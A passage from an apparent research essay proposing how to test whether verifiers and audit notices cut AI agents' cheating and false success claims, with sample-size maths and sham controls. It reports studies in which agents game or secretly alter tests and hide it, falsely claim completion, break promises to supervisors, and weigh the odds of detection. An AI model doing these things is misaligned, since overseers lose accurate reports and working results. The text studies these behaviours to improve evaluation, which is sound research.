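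Other results also show that prompt wording can reduce cheating without a verifier. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a brief instruction not to game the tests reduced cheating in most of the eight models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested a sentence telling agents to follow the specification when a test contradicted it and to report the conflict. Five models that had cheated in 88% of comparable runs never cheated when given that sentence. A company that rewrites its prompt when it adds a verifier could easily attribute the new prompt's effect to the verifier.

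Ozer and Nti also tested a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. Across 600 runs with five models, the notice cut the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, but the 95% interval ran from a 65% reduction to a 2% increase. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the notice and 75% with it. The cheating rates of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed, but when they cheated with the notice in place, their reasoning was much more likely to include the possibility of detection. Two Claude models never cheated, so the notice could not lower their rates.

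Telling agents that they are monitored can also increase the behavior that monitoring is meant to deter. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) told agents in 420 small teams not to discuss their tasks in a shared chat. They also told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat, and forbidden discussion was about twice as common in those teams.

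Cheating and false claims are different outcomes, since an agent that special-cases a test and says so hasn't misled anyone. When Ghosh asked agents for a final report, they disclosed the special case in all 55 of the cheating runs examined. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs. How researchers ask for a report can therefore matter at least as much as a warning about a reviewer.

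In one pilot, Ghosh gave an agent 40 impossible problems and told it in the instructions for 20 of them that a reviewer would read its report. None of the 40 final reports falsely claimed success, so the pilot couldn't show whether such a notice prevents false claims.

There is stronger evidence that a model's beliefs about how it will be assessed can affect its honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training and trained them further on invented documents about what the grader rewarded. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40%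 and 24%. These versions had no safety training, and the documents changed what the model thought would earn a reward, not whether it expected anyone to check.

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. Telling agents that a verifier will check their work has the same problem. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers told a model that its monitor was out of service. Before any extra training, 48% of its responses accepted this, and a third of those cheated. None of the responses that doubted the notice cheated. Agents in a group with no verifier may also suspect that someone is checking, which would make announcing a verifier look less effective than it is.

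*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ only in one inserted condition. Some conditions hint that nobody will check the agent's work carefully, for example because the system accepts the agent's own review status. Comparing the tasks in these pairs could isolate the effect of expecting a check, but the main results combine them with pairs that add pressure, rewards or conflicting goals.

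### Why the share of failures misleads

The share of failed runs with a false claim, which researchers often report, is a poor measure of a verifier's effect if the verifier also changes which runs fail. The table starts from the same 1,000 runs and assumes the agent reported honestly in the 110 failed runs without a false claim.

| | Failures | False claims | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
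|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 200 | 90 | 45% | 9% |
| Agent repairs 80 falsely claimed failures | 120 | 10 | 8% | 1% |
| Agent repairs 100 honest failures | 100 | 90 | 90% | 9% |
| Agent repairs nothing but admits 80 more failures | 200 | 10 | 5% | 1% |

If the agent fixes 100 failures it had reported honestly, false claims double as a share of failures even though their number stays the same. Users are still better off, because 100 more runs end in finished work.

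If an agent falsely claims to have completed 90 tasks, it can reduce its false claims to 10 either by completing 80 of those tasks or by admitting that it failed them. The number of failures falls only in the first case, so an experiment needs that number to distinguish better work from more honest reporting. It should therefore report failures and false claims separately, each as a share of all the runs assigned to a group.

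Random assignment makes the runs in each group comparable at the start, but the failures left at the end may differ in difficulty and kind. This can matter a lot when failure rates differ, as in the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of all runs and Claude Fable 5 in 39%. Among incomplete reviews, the order reverses, with 64% for Sonnet and 74% for Fable, because Fable completed more of its reviews.

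Including some impossible tasks would help, because every run on them fails. Repair can't change the number of failures, so any fall in false claims must come from filtering or different reporting. The result might not carry over to solvable tasks, so the impossible tasks should supplement the main set.

### Six groups on the same tasks

A better experiment would give every group identical tasks and randomly assign each run to one of the six conditions below. Each row adds or changes one main feature, so comparing it with the row above isolates that feature's effect.

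| Group | What happens when the agent tries to finish | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | The system accepts the work | |
| Silent verifier | The agent expects a check, but the verdict changes nothing | Expecting a check |
| Plain rejection | The system sends the work back once with a fixed message | Another attempt |
| Transcript judge | A judge reads the record and returns findings | Findings from the record |
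| Live-state check | A verifier queries the environment and returns findings | Evidence from the environment |
| Acting verifier | The verifier can also operate a copy of the environment | The ability to act |

The last five groups should receive the same announcement. The announcement can be true even for the group with the silent verifier, because that verifier does check the work and store a verdict. Each run should start in a fresh session so that the agent can't learn from earlier runs that nothing happens after the check.

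Experimenters should also announce that a check will happen regardless of what the agent reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models left more out of their explanations when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported. If only a completion claim triggers a check, an agent might avoid it by reporting vaguely, which would lower the count of false claims without making its reports more useful.

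To test the effect of expecting a check, the experiment needs one more small group that gets a plain reminder to report honestly but no mention of a verifier. Without this group, the experiment would have the same ambiguity as Ghosh's.

Researchers can measure filtering without a separate group by recording each claim before the verifier sees it, then comparing the claims the agent made with those the system released. To measure the effect of revealing the success condition, they can state it exactly in a random half of each group's runs. This matters because the longer prompt in Orzechowski and colleagues' storage study sharply cut false reports without any gate.

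An experiment should give both the transcript judge and the live-state check the full success condition. Otherwise the live-state check might do better because it has the requirements, not because it can query the environment. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison, in which the two kinds of reviewer had different information.

All groups need the same limits on time, model use and the number of times an agent can be sent back to work, because an agent that hits a limit may never make a claim, as in the robot study by Lyu and colleagues. But equal limits don't guarantee equal spending. In the coding study by Zhang and colleagues, plain rejection cost considerably more than independent review.

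A further version could separate the verdict from the findings by running the live-state check in the background and sending the fixed rejection message only when the check fails. Comparing this version with blanket rejection would show how much it helps to know which runs to reopen, and comparing it with the full live-state check would show how much it helps to tell the agent what is wrong.

All the groups should run during the same period, in random order. When Ghosh later repeated 20 of the problems without any added sentence, Sonnet cheated on 10 of them, up from 6 the first time. That difference could be chance, but a change in the model or service could produce the same difference. Ghosh then ran new groups side by side and again found a large effect, with cheating in 24 of 60 runs without a notice and 6 of 60 with the notice about recording.

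### Sham controls

Adding a verifier also adds text to the agent's context, and extra text may change the agent's behaviour regardless of its content. An experiment can control for this with a sham treatment, which has the same form as the real one but lacks the part researchers think is useful.

Zhang, Xu and Chen used a sham control in a separate experiment on planning. Some retail agents received a prewritten plan for the task. Others received a sham plan with the same label and word count, made of words from the store's policy in random order. Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points more than the sham plans did (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4).

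The experiment also compared the sham plans with no plan at all, because a harmful sham would make the real plans look better than they were. The sham group scored 1.9 points higher than the group with no plan, with an interval from about -3.5 to 7.1, so there was no sign of harm. The evidence that the real plans help is still modest, because a 95% interval for their benefit would run from about 0 to 14 points if the estimate's errors are roughly normal.

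The experiment also kept every run in its assigned group, even if the conversation ended before the agent received its plan. In 25 pairs, at least one run ended this early. Excluding those pairs gives a similar result, 7.5 points. A verifier experiment needs the same rule because an announcement could change how many agents try to finish, and dropping the ones that don't would make the groups less comparable.

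A sham verifier report made of shuffled words controls for the amount of text but not for whether the text makes sense. A better sham would be a fluent, accurate report of the same length that covers only requirements the agent has already met. If real findings still led to more repairs than this sham did, neither the extra text nor receiving a review would be likely to explain the difference.

Ozer and colleagues used a simpler control in their chat experiment. Every team had a fourth member, which either posted a fixed message or stayed silent. Any difference between the teams must come from the message, because they all had the same number of members and the same chat.

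### A grader with different evidence

The grader should use evidence that the verifier doesn't have. Otherwise, errors they share will make the verifier look more accurate than it is, and can make other verifiers look less accurate. Suppose the live-state check and the grader both read only a file's size. If a transcript judge correctly rejects a file with the right size but the wrong contents, the grader will count that as a false rejection. A grader that compared the contents would avoid this error.

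Ghosh's experiments offer a useful model. After the agent's session closes, Ghosh's software copies the agent's files and runs hidden tests on the copy. It also logs the agent's actions where the agent can't reach the log. In three runs, the log showed that Sonnet had changed a test, run it and restored it, which left no trace in the final files.

A grader that uses different evidence from the verifier can still be wrong. *Veritas* reports a grader for a gene-analysis task that doesn't penalise wrongly listed genes. Compared with that grader, a verifier that rejected a list padded with wrong genes would seem too strict. People who don't know which experimental group a run came from should therefore review a sample of runs, including some on which the verifier and grader agree.

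### How many runs and tasks

Suppose the aim is to detect a fall in false claims from 9% to 6% of all runs. With a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number of runs needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.03² ≈ 1,200.

The first bracket sets the error rates, the second measures the random variation between runs, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. Six groups would need about 7,200 runs, or 1,200 per group. Detecting a fall half as large, to 7.5% false claims, would take about 5,300 runs per group. Testing all five comparisons for the original three-point fall, with a strict correction for multiple tests, would take about 1,800 per group.

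Researchers can test the effect of expecting a check more efficiently by pooling groups. The five groups told about a check are identical until an agent first tries to finish, so researchers can compare the first claims from all 6,000 of their runs with those from the 1,200 runs without a verifier. This raises the chance of detecting a three-point fall in the rate of false claims to more than 90%.

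These calculations treat every run as independent, but repeated runs of the same task tend to fail in similar ways. Using the same tasks in every group removes much of the problem because a hard task then affects all the groups. This doesn't help if the verifier works better on some tasks than on others.

Suppose a verifier cuts false claims by 30 percentage points on one task in ten and does nothing on the rest, so the average fall is three points. If researchers spread 1,200 runs per group over only 50 tasks, their chance of detecting that fall is roughly 45%, because the sample may include too few tasks on which the verifier helps. More runs of the same 50 tasks could raise the chance to only about 65%. Spreading the original 1,200 runs over 300 tasks would raise it to about 70%.

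The analysis must also reflect this. Zhang, Xu and Chen estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, each with all its runs, rather than individual runs.

Models also differ, and most experiments include only a few, so the average result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Zhang, Xu and Chen recalculated the planning effect leaving out one model at a time. It stayed positive, between 5.1 and 10.2 points, but the 90% interval included zero when they left out either of two models. In a later addition to Ozer and Nti's experiment, the auditor notice cut Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run with or without the notice.

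The choice of domain raises the same issue on a larger scale. Advani's telecom result comes from one domain that differs from the others in many ways besides dual control. Results can vary widely even between similar coding tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the problems with one altered test in Ghosh's first main study, but in none of the 120 runs in Ozer and Nti's study, which used different problems.

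A convincing experiment would therefore cover several domains, such as bookings, file storage, software repair and desktop work, with all six groups in each. Some tasks should leave a stored value that shows whether the work is done, and others should require the verifier to test the result, for example by logging in with a new password. If the acting verifier did better only on the second kind, that would be good evidence that its ability to act caused the improvement.
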